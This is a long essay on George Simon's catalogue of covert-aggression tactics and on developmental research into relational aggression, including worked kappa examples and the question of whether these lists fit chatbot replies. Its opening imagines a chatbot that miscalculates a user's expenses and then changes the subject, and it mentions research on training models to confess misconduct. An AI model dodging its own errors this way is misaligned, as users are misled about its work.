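# Covert and relational aggression: the tactic lists of clinicians and developmental psychologists, and whether they describe chatbots

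## What the two kinds of list are and how such lists are tested

Covert aggression and relational aggression are both ways of harming people without openly attacking them. Covert aggression is the clinical psychologist George Simon's term for fighting to win or dominate while hiding the fight. Relational aggression means harming someone by damaging, or threatening to damage, their relationships or their acceptance by others. Clinicians have listed the tactics of manipulative adults, meaning the recognisable ways they act on other people to get something or escape blame. Developmental psychologists have listed the ways children hurt each other through friendship, such as gossip and exclusion. A chatbot that dodges a question or pleads with a user to stay can seem to be using tactics from these lists.

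Suppose a user asks a chatbot to add up a month of expenses and finds that the total is $180 too low. She asks how the mistake happened. The chatbot replies that keeping track of money is hard for everyone and offers to make a savings plan.

A reader of clinical books would call this invented reply diversion. In a passage of Simon's book *In Sheep's Clothing* that Casswiki reprints, Simon uses the term for manipulators who change the subject or dodge the issue when someone tries to pin them down, so as to keep attention off their own behaviour. An engineer would more likely look for a fault. The chatbot may have no record of how it arrived at the sum, and so nothing to report, or its operator may have told it to bring up the savings planner whenever a user mentions money. Simon's definition includes a purpose, and we cannot tell from the words alone whether there was one.

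Some of the causes of such a reply are well known. A chatbot's language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of human writing, as Scientific American's *ChatGPT Explains Why AIs like ChatGPT Should Be Regulated* said of the early ChatGPT. People in that writing change the subject when someone catches them out, so a model can learn to do the same without anyone designing it to. The developer then has people score or compare replies, and trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer a warm offer of help to a bare admission of error, the model will make such offers more often. Finally, the operator adds a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user normally does not see. Schneier on Security's *Can You Trust AI?* (2023) gave the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose secret rules researchers had uncovered; the rules were largely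 benign but could change at any time. Training can also make a model more candid. OpenAI researchers have got a model to follow a task with what they call a confession, an account of its own work that usually admits to any misconduct, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*.

### Where the lists come from

The clinical lists come from casework with adults, in Simon's case largely with people who had been manipulated. He told Frank, in *The Psychology of Manipulation*, that clients kept coming to him depressed and confused. Each instinctively distrusted someone in their life, and that person had them thinking they were crazy for it. After years of such stories he wrote *In Sheep's Clothing*, which lists tactics such as denial, diversion, guilt-tripping and playing the victim. On his website, he says he has studied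 "disturbed and disordered characters" for over 45 years. The list is meant to help people recognise what someone is doing to them. The publisher, Parkhurst Brothers, advertises the book as a guide to manipulators' power tactics and to changing the terms on which one deals with an abuser. It may be sensible for a list with that purpose to be too broad, since missing a real manipulator can do more harm than briefly suspecting an honest friend.

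Simon takes the book's long run as a bestseller as a sign of how well it describes the problem. It is a sign that many readers recognise the descriptions, but that is only some evidence of accuracy, because people also recognise themselves in horoscopes. A caseload of victims also can't show whether changing the subject distinguishes manipulators from other people, because that requires knowing how often other people do it.

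Developmental psychologists started from children's peer groups and wanted to measure differences between children. Murray-Close, Ostrov and Crick (2007) define relational aggression as harming others by removing relationships or threatening to do so. This includes spreading malicious lies or secrets, giving the silent treatment and shutting a peer out of an activity. A common way to measure it is peer nomination, in which children name the classmates who fit a description. In *Emotional pathways to aggression*, early adolescents received a list of participating classmates and a series of descriptions. For each description, they confidentially picked any number of classmates of their own gender who fitted it. Classmates are well placed to see everyday behaviour, and asking them avoids some of the bias in self-report, where children may give answers that make them look good. Children whom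 nobody names also receive a score, which provides a comparison that a clinician's caseload lacks.

### Agreement between coders

To use either list on chatbot replies, a researcher has to turn it into a codebook, the written definitions and rules by which people or models label passages of text. The obvious thing to check first is inter-rater agreement: how far coders working independently give the same label to the same passage. A plain percentage is misleading here, because some agreement comes free. Two coins tossed together will match about half the time, as Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, point out. Kappa corrects for this:

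kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. There are several ways to estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, the common version, estimates it as if each coder tossed a coin weighted to come up "yes" as often as that coder actually says yes (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025, *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*).

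Take 100 chatbot replies and two coders looking for diversion. Both say yes to 20 replies and both say no to 60. On another 10 only the first coder says yes, and on the last 10 only the second does. They agree on 80 replies, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder has said yes to 30 and no to 70, which gives:

chance agreement = (0.30 × 0.30) + (0.70 × 0.70) = 0.58

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

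Now take a rarer tactic, say a veiled threat. Both coders say yes to 2 replies and no to 90, with 4 disagreements each way. Observed agreement is up to 0.92. But each coder has said yes to only 6 replies and no to 94:

chance agreement = (0.06 × 0.06) + (0.94 × 0.94) ≈ 0.887

kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

Raw agreement rose by twelve points while kappa fell by almost half. In nearly all of the 92 agreements, both coders answered no. A coder who answered no to every reply would agree with either of them on 94 replies, more than they agreed on with each other, but kappa would be 0. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend also looking at positive agreement, which is twice the number of replies that both coders marked yes, divided by the total number of yeses they gave. It is 0.67 in the first example and 0.33 in the second, which means that when one coder in the second example reports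 a veiled threat, the other agrees one time in three.

Kowalska and colleagues describe a case much like the second example, in which two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which dogs were fit to breed. The specialists agreed on 53, or 88%, yet kappa was only 0.18, because almost every dog passed and they jointly rejected just one. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the counts so that passes and rejections were about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

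Kappa can be high even when a category is rare, provided the raters agree on the rare cases. The same two specialists also graded 58 right eyes, where rejections were again rare, disagreed about one, and scored 0.91. On the left eyes, their agreement about rejections was only 22%, so for anyone who cares about the rejections, the kappa of 0.18 is a better guide than the 88%. The complaint that kappa is unfair to rare categories still has some force, because the same kappa can mean different things at different frequencies. Kowalska and colleagues also call the usual cut-offs for "fair" or "good" agreement somewhat arbitrary. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes the growing popularity of a rival to Cohen's version that estimates chance differently.

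Kappa for a rare tactic can also change considerably when a single judgment changes. In the second example above, turning one disagreement into a joint yes raises kappa from 0.29 to 0.42, while the same change in the first example raises it only from 0.52 to 0.55. Vanbelle and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Kappa is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.7. Much of the disagreement comes from one obstetrician, who flags 12 traces where the others flag between 6 and 9. Without that obstetrician, average agreement between pairs rises from 73% to 88%. Low agreement may therefore reflect one coder's threshold and provide little evidence about the definitions.

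The natural remedy is to collect more examples of the rare tactics. *MentalManip* (2024), a set of dialogues labelled for manipulation, bases its list of techniques on Simon's work. Because manipulative language is relatively sparse in conversation, the researchers filtered their material, partly by searching for key phrases, and ended up with 4,876 dialogues to annotate. Filtering gives coders more examples to agree on, but their agreement may not carry over to ordinary conversation, where the tactics are rarer. A phrase search will also tend to favour tactics that have stock phrases over those that don't, such as a quiet change of subject.

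### Consistency, structure and validity

Agreement between coders does not show that the items on a list are of interest, because two people could also agree perfectly on which replies contain the letter q. The remaining tests measure how the items relate to one another and to anything outside the list.

Internal consistency is the degree to which a scale's items rise and fall together across people. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, increases with both the number of items and the strength of their correlations. *Is sexism associated with the use of relational aggression by young adults?* illustrates how alpha can mislead. The researchers used two scales of relational aggression, one with five items about using it as a means to an end (such as being cold to a friend until the friend gives in) and one with six items about using it in reaction to others. Earlier studies had reported alphas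 of .71 to .78 for scales from the same questionnaire. The researchers found .54 and .63, which they judged unsatisfactory.

The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which questionnaire items vary together and so may measure the same thing. They used its confirmatory form, in which the researcher specifies the grouping in advance and checks how well the data fit it. The data fitted the two intended scales well, which is compatible with the low alpha. An alpha of .54 from five items corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.19 between items, but correlations that weak can still follow the expected pattern. With ten items of the same quality, alpha would be about .70. A low alpha on a short scale is therefore a reason to distrust individual scores, but a much weaker reason to reject the distinction the scales are based on.

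Factor analysis can also help to build a list. The personality psychologist David Buss used it on the tactics that adults use in close relationships and arrived at twelve, including charm, coercion and the silent treatment. His list also includes reason, which few victims would complain about. People who guilt-trip might also shame and play the victim, all to about the same degree. If so, a clinical catalogue that lists the three separately could still help a victim to spot each tactic, but a researcher using it would be measuring one thing under three names.

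Construct validity is evidence that a measure captures the concept it is named after and not something else. In peer nominations, children may name a classmate they dislike for anything unpleasant, so a score for relational aggression could partly measure unpopularity. Two coders might agree on every reply in which the chatbot changes the subject and still not have found diversion in Simon's sense. One way to check would be to ask the same chatbot about other people's mistakes. If it changes the subject just as often when the user got the total wrong, the coders have probably been measuring how poorly it stays on topic.

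A measure also gains credibility if it predicts something people care about. Murray-Close and colleagues followed relational aggression over time in middle childhood and found that its trajectories were associated with maladjustment. This is good evidence that the scores reflect something important, although the association doesn't show whether the aggression leads to the maladjustment, the maladjustment leads to the aggression, or neither. For the chatbot with the wrong total, a comparable outcome would be whether users who get the savings plan leave the error in their accounts more often than users who get a straight answer.

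## Covert aggression and George Simon's catalogue of tactics

Simon uses "aggression" for any fight to get what one wants, with or without violence. The fight is overt if the person is open about it and covert if they hide it, as Simon (2018) writes in *Manipulative People*, an extract from *In Sheep's Clothing* (1996) on the blog Sanctuary for the Abused. Hiding it matters because people tend to resist an attack they can see.

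In Simon's theory, fighting isn't wrong in itself. He told Frank that people fight more than they do anything else, and he calls a fight assertive if it is for something just and respects the other person's rights and feelings. Covert aggression therefore requires both a selfish aim and concealment, and an onlooker can seldom see either. If a colleague praises your report and then asks you to take her Saturday shift, whether she is manipulating you depends partly on whether she liked the report.

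Simon accepts that nearly everyone behaves this way now and then, and he reserves the term "covert-aggressive personality" for people who do so habitually. In *Character Disturbance* (2011) he made them one type among several, and Casswiki's *Character Disturbance* describes that book as a broader rewrite of the first. Simon contrasts disturbed characters with neurotic people, who have a working conscience and suffer from their conflicts with it. In his view, disturbed characters have too little conscience to suffer in that way, so they need correction more than insight into hidden pain. Simon also thinks that disturbed characters are becoming more common and neurosis less so. His own practice is weak evidence for this, since a psychologist who writes a bestseller about manipulators will attract clients who have manipulators in their lives.

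### Passive aggression

Simon insists that covert aggression is different from passive aggression. Bakadesuyo's *This Is How To Deal With Passive Aggressive People* (2018) quotes his examples of passive aggression from the book, including pouting, the silent treatment and "forgetting" a favour out of anger. Passive aggressors get back at someone by not cooperating, while covert aggressors actively scheme to get something. In passages of *Character Disturbance* reproduced in Crying Out for Justice's *Covert aggression is not the same as passive aggression* (2013), Simon complains that clinicians as well as laypeople confuse the two.

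The confusion can do practical harm. A woman commenting on that post says well-meaning advisers told her former husband he was passive-aggressive. He bought books on the subject and insisted he was working on it, but would not acknowledge domestic violence.

Simon's usage roughly matches the old psychiatric one. The DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, used to include passive-aggressive personality disorder, defined as persistent passive resistance to reasonable expectations at work and in social life. Its editors moved the disorder to an appendix in the fourth edition and later dropped it, according to Psychology Fanatic's *Passive Aggressive*. Other writers distinguish passive from covert aggression differently, or barely distinguish them. *Passive-aggressive behavior* (Thomas, 2023) defines passive aggression as a "covert expression of anger", and *Passive aggression in Psychology*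 (Sutton, 2023) suggests that it can lead to covert aggression such as harmful gossip.

The silent treatment is hard to classify under Simon's distinction between passive and covert aggression. He calls it passive aggression, while Murray-Close and colleagues count it as relational aggression and Buss counts it as a manipulation tactic. A man who refuses to speak until his wife cancels a trip is passive in a sense, but he is trying to get something. Simon's own catalogue also includes a refusal to listen, which he calls active. The distinction works better if it depends on whether the person wants revenge or a concession, rather than on how much he does or says, though he may well want both.

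### The catalogue

The extract lists 14 tactics. A 2011 Goodreads review lists 18 from the book's ninth chapter, adding evasion, feigning innocence, feigning ignorance or confusion, and brandishing anger. Another Goodreads review gives the same 14 as the extract, so the longer list probably comes from a later edition. The definitions below follow Simon's text for the 14 and readers' accounts for the other four.

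| Tactic | What the person does | Overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Refuses to admit a harmful act that they clearly committed | Lying, feigning innocence |
| Selective inattention | Ignores warnings, pleas or wishes that get in the way | Simon says people mistake it for denial |
| Rationalization | Offers a plausible excuse for harmful conduct | Minimization, playing the servant |
| Diversion | Changes the subject or dodges the issue | Evasion |
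| Evasion | Answers a direct question vaguely | Diversion, lying |
| Lying | Deceives, often by distorting the truth or leaving part of it out | Simon includes deliberate vagueness |
| Minimization | Claims that the harm was slighter than others say | Simon calls it denial coupled with rationalization |
| Covert intimidation | Makes veiled threats | Simon includes guilt-tripping and shaming |
| Guilt-tripping | Suggests that a conscientious person is selfish or uncaring | Covert intimidation, playing the victim |
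| Shaming | Uses sarcasm and put-downs to make someone feel inadequate | Covert intimidation |
| Playing the victim | Presents themselves as suffering, to win sympathy | Guilt-tripping, vilifying the victim |
| Vilifying the victim | Casts the person they are hurting as the aggressor | Playing the victim, projecting the blame |
| Playing the servant | Passes off ambition as service to a cause or a person | Rationalization |
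| Seduction | Flatters or supports someone to win their trust | Few |
| Projecting the blame | Finds someone else to hold responsible | Vilifying the victim, diversion |
| Feigning innocence | Acts as though they did nothing wrong | Denial |
| Feigning ignorance or confusion | Plays dumb about the matter at hand | Selective inattention |
| Brandishing anger | Puts on a show of anger to make someone back off | Covert intimidation, though hardly covert |

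The tactics overlap so much that the number 18 means little. Catalogues of defence mechanisms vary in length for the same reason. McWilliams, in *Secondary Defensive Processes*, reports that one author listed 48, two others listed 18, and the fourth edition of the DSM listed 31.

Simon's case histories show people using several tactics in a single conversation. In one, a father called Joe wants his daughter Lisa to get straight A's again, and his wife Mary has misgivings about how hard he pushes Lisa. Joe tells Mary that any good parent would do the same. Simon interprets this as rationalization, because it excuses the pushing, and as guilt-tripping and shaming, because it makes Mary feel that she doesn't care enough about her child. Joe then asks Simon how anyone could rule out a learning disability without testing for one, and Simon takes this as another attempt to shame Mary. A worried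 father with no wish to dominate anyone might reasonably ask the same question, so Simon's reading depends on what else he believes about Joe.

Simon's catalogue includes tactics with two different purposes. Seduction and playing the servant help someone get what they want before any quarrel begins. Most of the others help them escape blame after somebody has objected, and these overlap with the defence mechanisms of older psychology.

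### Tactic or defence mechanism

A defence mechanism, in psychodynamic theory, is a largely unconscious way of keeping painful thoughts or feelings out of awareness. McWilliams cites the psychologist Phebe Cramer for the point that defences, unlike deliberate coping, are automatic and unintended. Three of Simon's tactics look much like the forms of denial described in New World Encyclopedia's *Defense mechanism*. A person may reject a painful fact outright, accept the fact but deny that it is serious, or accept that it is serious but deny responsibility. Simon would call these denial, minimization and something close to projecting the blame. An article in Counseling Today likewise describes people from families that hide their anger as protecting themselves through "blaming, denial and projection".

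Simon knows this tradition and thinks it gets aggressive people wrong. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A defence mechanism protects a person from painful feelings, especially shame and guilt.
2. Whether an act is defensive depends on its main purpose at the time.
3. When aggressive personalities deny, make excuses or blame others, their main purpose is to keep their position, gain power or remove whatever stands in their way.
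4. So these acts are offensive tactics, however automatic they may look.
5. Anyone who sees the aggressor as on the defensive is also in more danger, because she will misjudge what he is about to do.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Simon supports it partly by saying that such people have little shame or guilt to defend against. He told Frank that guilting a grandiose narcissist doesn't work, because the narcissist lacks the capacity for guilt. If that is right, the narcissist's tactics can't be defences against guilt. But Simon's own definition of rationalization treats it as partly defensive. He writes that the excuse keeps other people off the aggressor's back and also quiets any qualms of conscience he might have. An aggressor with no qualms would need the excuse only for the first purpose, but quieting one's conscience is what a defence mechanism is supposed to do.

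Simon also attacks the therapists' saying that "only hurt people hurt people". He told Frank that he has met hundreds of deeply hurt people who would never hurt a fly. These people don't refute the saying, because it is about people who do harm. To refute it, Simon would need examples of cruel people who were never badly hurt themselves. He believes there are many, who never got the guidance from which a conscience develops, but he offers Frank no evidence about their histories.

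Simon's best case is James, a minister who neglects his family while insisting that he is only a humble servant of a noble cause. James makes time for a weekend with his wife only after he learns that his marital problems could cost him a seat on the Elders' Council. Simon concludes that James knew all along that he was being dishonest. The timing suggests that James was motivated by ambition. It is weaker evidence about what he knew, because a threat can also end a sincere denial, as when a smoker who has dismissed every warning quits after his first heart attack.

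Existing measures of defences don't settle the dispute either. Trained observers can apply the Defense Mechanisms Rating Scales to interviews, and there is also a 30-item self-report form and a Q-sort version, in which a rater sorts statements by how well they describe the person. Raters may well agree that a patient is using denial, but using the scales means assuming that the behaviour is a defence, much as using Simon's list means assuming that it is a tactic.

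One more useful observation is what the person does when there is nobody to influence. In Macmillan's textbook example of denial, a student who hasn't prepared for tomorrow's final tells himself that it isn't an important exam and goes to a movie. His only audience is himself, so it is hard to call this a tactic. If a husband plays down his drinking both to his wife and in his private diary, that supports the defensive reading, whereas an accurate diary would support Simon's.

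Another test is whether the person acts on the knowledge he supposedly lacks. According to EBSCO, a person in denial has no access to the excluded idea in any form. A man who deletes the messages and then denies the affair is therefore not in denial in the clinical sense. This may be the most useful test outside a laboratory, because we don't have to guess what he feels.

An experiment could also vary the stakes and the shame separately. Suppose an employee denies having lost a client's file, and her manager promises not to penalize her for admitting it, though the admission would be just as embarrassing. She should now be readier to admit it if she was fighting to keep her position, but should keep denying it if she was protecting herself from shame. The predictions would reverse if the manager kept the penalty but made the mistake less shameful, perhaps by admitting that he once lost a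 file himself. Real people would give messier results, but a consistent pattern over many such trials would provide evidence about the motive for denial that no case history can.

I expect many denials are both. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves partly because it helps them deceive others, since a liar who believes his own story has no nervousness to hide. Simon himself describes denial as a way aggressors lie "to themselves as well as to others". If so, the same denial can spare a man some shame and keep his wife quiet, and there may be no definite answer as to which purpose is the main one.

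The fifth premise amounts to advice about which mistake to risk. A woman living with a dangerous man probably does better to treat his denials as tactics, whatever he believes. The advice is less safe elsewhere. In another of Simon's cases, a girl called Amanda tells her mother, Jenny, that Jenny hates her. Jenny asks whether she can risk being so firm if Amanda believes it. Simon answers that Amanda's belief is "almost irrelevant", because Jenny is letting it excuse her daughter's aggression. Firmness about schoolwork may be right either way. But a child who believes her mother hates her also needs to hear that it isn't true, and a mother who has learned to listen for tactics might not think to tell her.

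### Habit and awareness

What Is Codependency's *Covert Tactics Manipulators Use to Control and Confuse You* reports Simon's view that the tactics become so habitual that people use them by reflex, without thinking, yet remain conscious of them. He put it more strongly to Frank: "They know exactly what they're doing. Otherwise they wouldn't be doing it." The second sentence of that quotation doesn't support the first, because people bite their nails and interrupt their friends without knowing that they are doing it.

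His account of how manipulation begins doesn't require awareness either. Small children find that they can't win an open fight with their stronger parents, so they try playing on a parent's sympathy. This sometimes works, and over time it becomes a habit. Reward alone could produce this habit, much as a dog that sometimes gets scraps learns to whine at the table.

A habit of this kind may also continue after it stops serving its purpose. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. The rats pressed less, so they had apparently been pressing to get the food. But Adams found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food.

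Someone who has played the victim for thirty years might keep doing it with a friend who has already agreed to help. Wanting to win would then explain how the behaviour began, but the person would no longer be trying to win. Simon holds that a tactic can be habitual and still aim at winning, and we could test this by checking whether it stops when there is nothing left to win. The answer also matters for treatment, because pointing out a habit can help someone break it, whereas Simon thinks it's useless to enlighten a manipulator who already sees what he is doing and disagrees that it's wrong.

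### When a denial counts as proof

Simon defines denial as refusing to admit a harmful act that the person "clearly" committed, so applying the label correctly requires knowing about the act first. Some of his practical advice does not require this knowledge. In a passage that Bakadesuyo quotes, he writes that most direct questions have a simple, direct answer, and that anyone who gets more, less or something else can assume some degree of manipulation.

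An innocent person would struggle to pass this test. Saying she didn't do it counts as denial, explaining herself counts as rationalization, crying counts as playing the victim, and calling the accusation unfair counts as vilifying the accuser. Anger and silence are also on the list.

How much a denial should count against someone depends on how often innocent people deny accusations, and they nearly always do. Suppose 100 people are accused and 50 of them are guilty. If 45 of the guilty and 49 of the innocent deny the accusation, the chance that someone who denies it is guilty is 45/94, or about 48%. That is slightly below the 50% chance before anyone spoke, so the denial is very weak evidence of innocence.

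Some readers have applied Simon's book to their own relatives. Parkhurst Brothers advertises it with praise from a woman who describes her mother-in-law as immature and manipulative. She says several counsellors tried to get her to accept the older woman, and only the book taught her how to cope. Under the extract on Sanctuary for the Abused, a woman from another family praises the book for helping her and her husband identify their son's wife as a manipulator. She writes that when they met the couple with a pastor, "issues were minimized" and she and her husband came out as the bad guys. Both women may be right, but if the relatives they accuse had read the book too, they could have used it to describe their accusers.

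Bakadesuyo advises readers to look for a consistent pattern and ignore the odd lapse. This keeps them from misjudging people who only occasionally dodge blame, but it doesn't help if they have mislabelled the individual acts. An innocent person who faces the same accusation twenty times will keep denying it, and those denials also form a consistent pattern. Simon gives better advice in his entry on lying, which is to obtain "specific, confirmable information". For example, a bank statement can show whether money is missing much more reliably than the accused person's manner can.

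### How Simon made the list, and how it compares with others

Simon built the list from casework, and he has reported no plan for choosing cases, no written coding rules and no second reader to check his labels. The bibliography of his 256-page *Character Disturbance* (2011) takes up two pages. His evidence is mainly vignettes that already include his interpretation, so readers cannot independently judge what people such as James or Joe said.

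Casework of this kind can establish that a behaviour occurs, describe it in useful detail, and even surprise the clinician. Simon told Frank that he had expected men to be more openly aggressive and women more covertly so, and that he found hardly any difference; he has had to confront a great many men about playing the victim. This suggests that he doesn't see only what he expects, but it's poor evidence that the sexes are equally manipulative, since it depends on who came to see him. Simon acknowledged this bias when Frank asked whether manipulators grow out of it, saying that he knows only the people who come to him.

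Simon's list would be stronger if other practitioners had arrived at the same tactics independently. It can be compared with four well-known catalogues. In 1984 activists in Duluth, Minnesota, drew up the Power and Control Wheel after group discussions with women whose partners had battered them. Patricia Evans described categories of verbal abuse in *The Verbally Abusive Relationship* (1992). The therapist Susan Forward's *Emotional Blackmail* (1997) is about people who exploit fear, obligation and guilt, and the psychologist Harriet Braiker's *Who's Pulling Your Strings?* (2004) explains manipulation through reward and punishment.

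| List | Subject | Shared with Simon | Missing from Simon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duluth wheel | Violent men's control over their partners | "Minimizing, denying and blaming"; intimidation | Isolation, control of money, use of the children |
| Evans | Verbal abuse between partners | Denial, diverting, blaming, trivializing, threats | Withholding, name-calling, giving orders |
| Forward | Pressure from someone close | Guilt, threats, displays of suffering | Enlisting allies, comparing the victim with others |
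| Braiker | How manipulators train their victims | Flattery, intimidation | Unpredictable rewards, one frightening outburst that leaves lasting fear |

Every list includes threats or intimidation, and Duluth, Evans and Simon all include denial, minimization and blame-shifting. I give this overlap some weight because the authors worked with different people, but the five lists are far from independent. The wheel and Evans's book came out before *In Sheep's Clothing*, and Simon served on a state commission on domestic abuse in Arkansas, a field in which the wheel is standard material. He also took some of his terms from the psychoanalytic tradition he disputes. McWilliams notes that Anna Freud's 1936 book included both denial and rationalization among the defences.

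Buss's twelve tactics make a better comparison because he derived them from questionnaires. They include charm and threats, as Simon's do, but nothing like denial or minimization. This is probably partly because Buss studied how people get someone else to do something or stop doing it. Escaping blame for something already done is a different task, so his results neither confirm nor contradict that part of Simon's catalogue.

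### The case against the word "manipulative"

Some clinicians object to this vocabulary. Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy, treated people with borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships and often self-harm. Staff frequently call such patients manipulative. In her 1993 treatment manual, Linehan argued that the staff are inferring an intention from an effect. A patient who cuts herself may get more attention from the ward, but she didn't necessarily do it for the attention. She may have been in unbearable pain. Linehan added that manipulation suggests skill, whereas these patients tend to influence others directly and rather badly.

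The objection applies to at least one popular extension of Simon's list. The Goodreads reader who listed his 18 tactics added threatening self-harm, which she says depressed or suicidal people can use to control those who love them. Some people surely do this, but a frightened person may also say that she wants to die because it is true, and a partner who has learned to treat such statements as a tactic could make a fatal mistake.

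The nursing researcher Len Bowers studied how staff in England's high-security hospitals saw patients with personality disorders. He reported in 2003 that "manipulation" covered a wide variety of behaviour, and that staff could find it hard to tell from ordinary conduct. The philosopher Nancy Potter (2006) also found the clinical use of the word ambiguous and asked for a more careful concept. The psychiatrist George Vaillant argues in *The Beginning of Wisdom Is Never Calling a Patient a Borderline* that the label "borderline" often reflects the therapist's unconscious reaction to a patient more than diagnostic precision. He doesn't deny that these patients can be very hard to treat, but he regards their behaviour as immature defences and asks therapists to notice their own reactions to it.

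Victims can make the strong reply that without the words they can't explain what is happening to them. Simon's first clients had no name for the problem, and commenters on the blog Crying Out for Justice describe their relief at getting one. One says the "fog" had made her less credible to others, and that the blog gave her words for her confusion. Another had recognised covert aggression that week and felt this had protected her. These women chose to comment on a sympathetic blog, so their comments don't show how often the names mislead people, but I see no reason to doubt that the names helped them.

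Much of the disagreement over the word "manipulative" comes from who is using it. A nurse who writes it in a patient's notes has power over the patient, and the next nurse may discount a real request for help. A woman who uses it to describe a husband who controls her money is usually in the weaker position, and may be speaking up for the first time. Both would often do better to describe the act. "He told me that he hadn't touched the account, and here is the withdrawal" gives a counsellor something to check and act on without first having to decide what sort of person he is.

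## Relational aggression in children and adults

Clinicians worked from victims' stories, while developmental psychologists were trying to explain why girls seemed to show so little aggression. For decades researchers had mostly counted hits, shoves and shouted insults, and by that count boys were far more aggressive. Bowie (2007) traces the idea of another kind of aggression back to 1969, when the psychologist Norma Feshbach studied how young children treated a newcomer to their group. The girls were more likely than the boys to ignore or exclude the newcomer. Researchers did little to measure this behaviour until years later, by which time it had three different names.

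### Three definitions

Lagerspetz, Björkqvist and Peltonen (1988) studied 167 Finnish schoolchildren aged 11 and 12 and described indirect aggression, in which the attacker harms someone by exploiting relationships within the group. Björkqvist, Lagerspetz and Kaukiainen (1992), in *Do Girls Manipulate and Boys Fight?*, emphasized concealment more. The attacker tries to cause pain while appearing not to intend any harm, which makes it hard for the victim to retaliate. Of the three notions, this is the closest to Simon's covert aggression.

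Crick and Grotpeter introduced the term "relational aggression" in *Relational Aggression, Gender, and Social-Psychological Adjustment* (1995), defining it as behaviour intended to significantly damage another child's friendships or feelings of inclusion in the peer group. The behaviour may be open or secret.

Galen and Underwood (1997), in *A Developmental Investigation of Social Aggression Among Children*, preferred the term "social aggression", which Robert Cairns and colleagues had used some years before. Social aggression is meant to damage someone's self-esteem, social status or both. It includes indirect acts such as spreading rumours and direct ones such as a look of disgust.

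Three invented playground incidents show where the definitions part:

| Incident | Indirect? | Relational? | Social? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia tells Zoe she won't be her friend unless Zoe gives up the swing | No, the threat is open | Yes | Yes, if Mia wants Zoe to feel unwanted |
| Mia rolls her eyes whenever Zoe speaks | Doubtful, since Zoe can see who is doing it | Only if Mia wants to shut Zoe out | Yes |
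| Mia secretly gets her older brother to trip Zoe up | Yes | No, the harm is a grazed knee | Only if Mia wants to humiliate her |

All three definitions cover a fourth case, in which Mia secretly starts a rumour so that the other children will drop Zoe. Questionnaires contain many such acts, whichever name the researchers use. In his 2001 commentary, *Different Names, Same Issue*, Björkqvist argued that the three groups were studying one thing. Archer and Coyne (2005) agreed in *An Integrated Review of Indirect, Relational, and Social Aggression*. They wrote that people use this kind of aggression to exclude victims or lower their status when a direct attack would be too risky. Coyne, Archer and Eslea (2006), in *We're not friends anymore! unless…*, found only limited evidence among adolescents for distinguishing the three forms of aggression.

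A researcher ranking adolescents may not need three scales if the same adolescents gossip, exclude people and roll their eyes. The definitions can still cover different acts, and the choice of definition matters a good deal with small children. Swit, Fite and Harty (2025), in *Zooming in on Early Aggression*, describe relational aggression in early childhood as mostly direct and immediate. They cite a study in which preschool educators and parents more often saw a child tell another "I won't play with you anymore" than try to turn others against a peer. A researcher looking only for hidden attacks would miss much of this aggression. A chatbot in a private conversation raises a similar problem, because it can threaten to end a friendship but has no third party to enlist.

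Each definition also requires an intention to harm, and without one the same acts can be innocent. A boy who stops playing with a classmate because the classmate hits him has withdrawn his friendship to protect himself. A girl who tells a teacher that her friend is cutting herself has passed on a secret, which may make the friend furious. Neither child is being aggressive, but classmates who saw only the result could easily nominate either one as aggressive.

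### Crick and Grotpeter's study

Crick and Grotpeter suspected that girls had looked unaggressive because researchers had measured the forms of aggression that boys prefer. They tested 491 children in the third to sixth grades at four public schools in a Midwestern town. The children named up to three classmates who fit each of a series of descriptions. Five described relational aggression, such as telling friends that you will stop liking them unless they do what you want, or keeping someone out of the group to get even. Three described overt aggression, such as hitting and pushing. The children also named the classmates they liked and disliked, and filled in questionnaires about their loneliness, depression and relations with peers.

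In a factor analysis, the relational items grouped together and apart from the overt ones. Both scales were internally consistent, with alphas of .83 for relational and .94 for overt aggression. The two scales correlated at .54.

Crick and Grotpeter then counted a child as aggressive in a given way if the child's score was more than one standard deviation above the average. The percentages they published correspond to these numbers of children:

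| Group | Boys (256) | Girls (235) |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly aggressive only | 40 | 1 |
| Relationally aggressive only | 5 | 41 |
| Both | 24 | 9 |
| Neither | 187 | 184 |

Crick and Grotpeter would have found 64 aggressive boys and 10 aggressive girls if they had measured only overt aggression. They found 69 boys and 51 girls by measuring relational aggression as well. This strongly supports their suspicion, at least in how classmates see each other. But a cut-off magnifies differences at the extremes, so the table makes boys and girls look more different than their average scores do. Children who expect girls to be catty may also notice it more when a girl leaves someone out.

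Relationally aggressive children were more disliked than other children and reported more loneliness, depression and isolation. The loneliness scores came from the children themselves and the aggression scores from their classmates, so a tendency to answer questions negatively can't explain that link. The finding about dislike is less secure, because classmates supplied both scores and may have nominated children as aggressive because they disliked them. Crick and Grotpeter tested the children only once, so they could not tell whether the loneliness or the aggression came first.

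Several of the descriptions include a motive, such as ignoring people "when mad" at them. A classmate who names a child for that item has to judge why the child ignored someone. Peer nomination therefore relies on the same kind of inference as a clinician's label, although the average of many classmates' judgments should be less idiosyncratic than one clinician's opinion.

### Asking classmates, teachers and the children themselves

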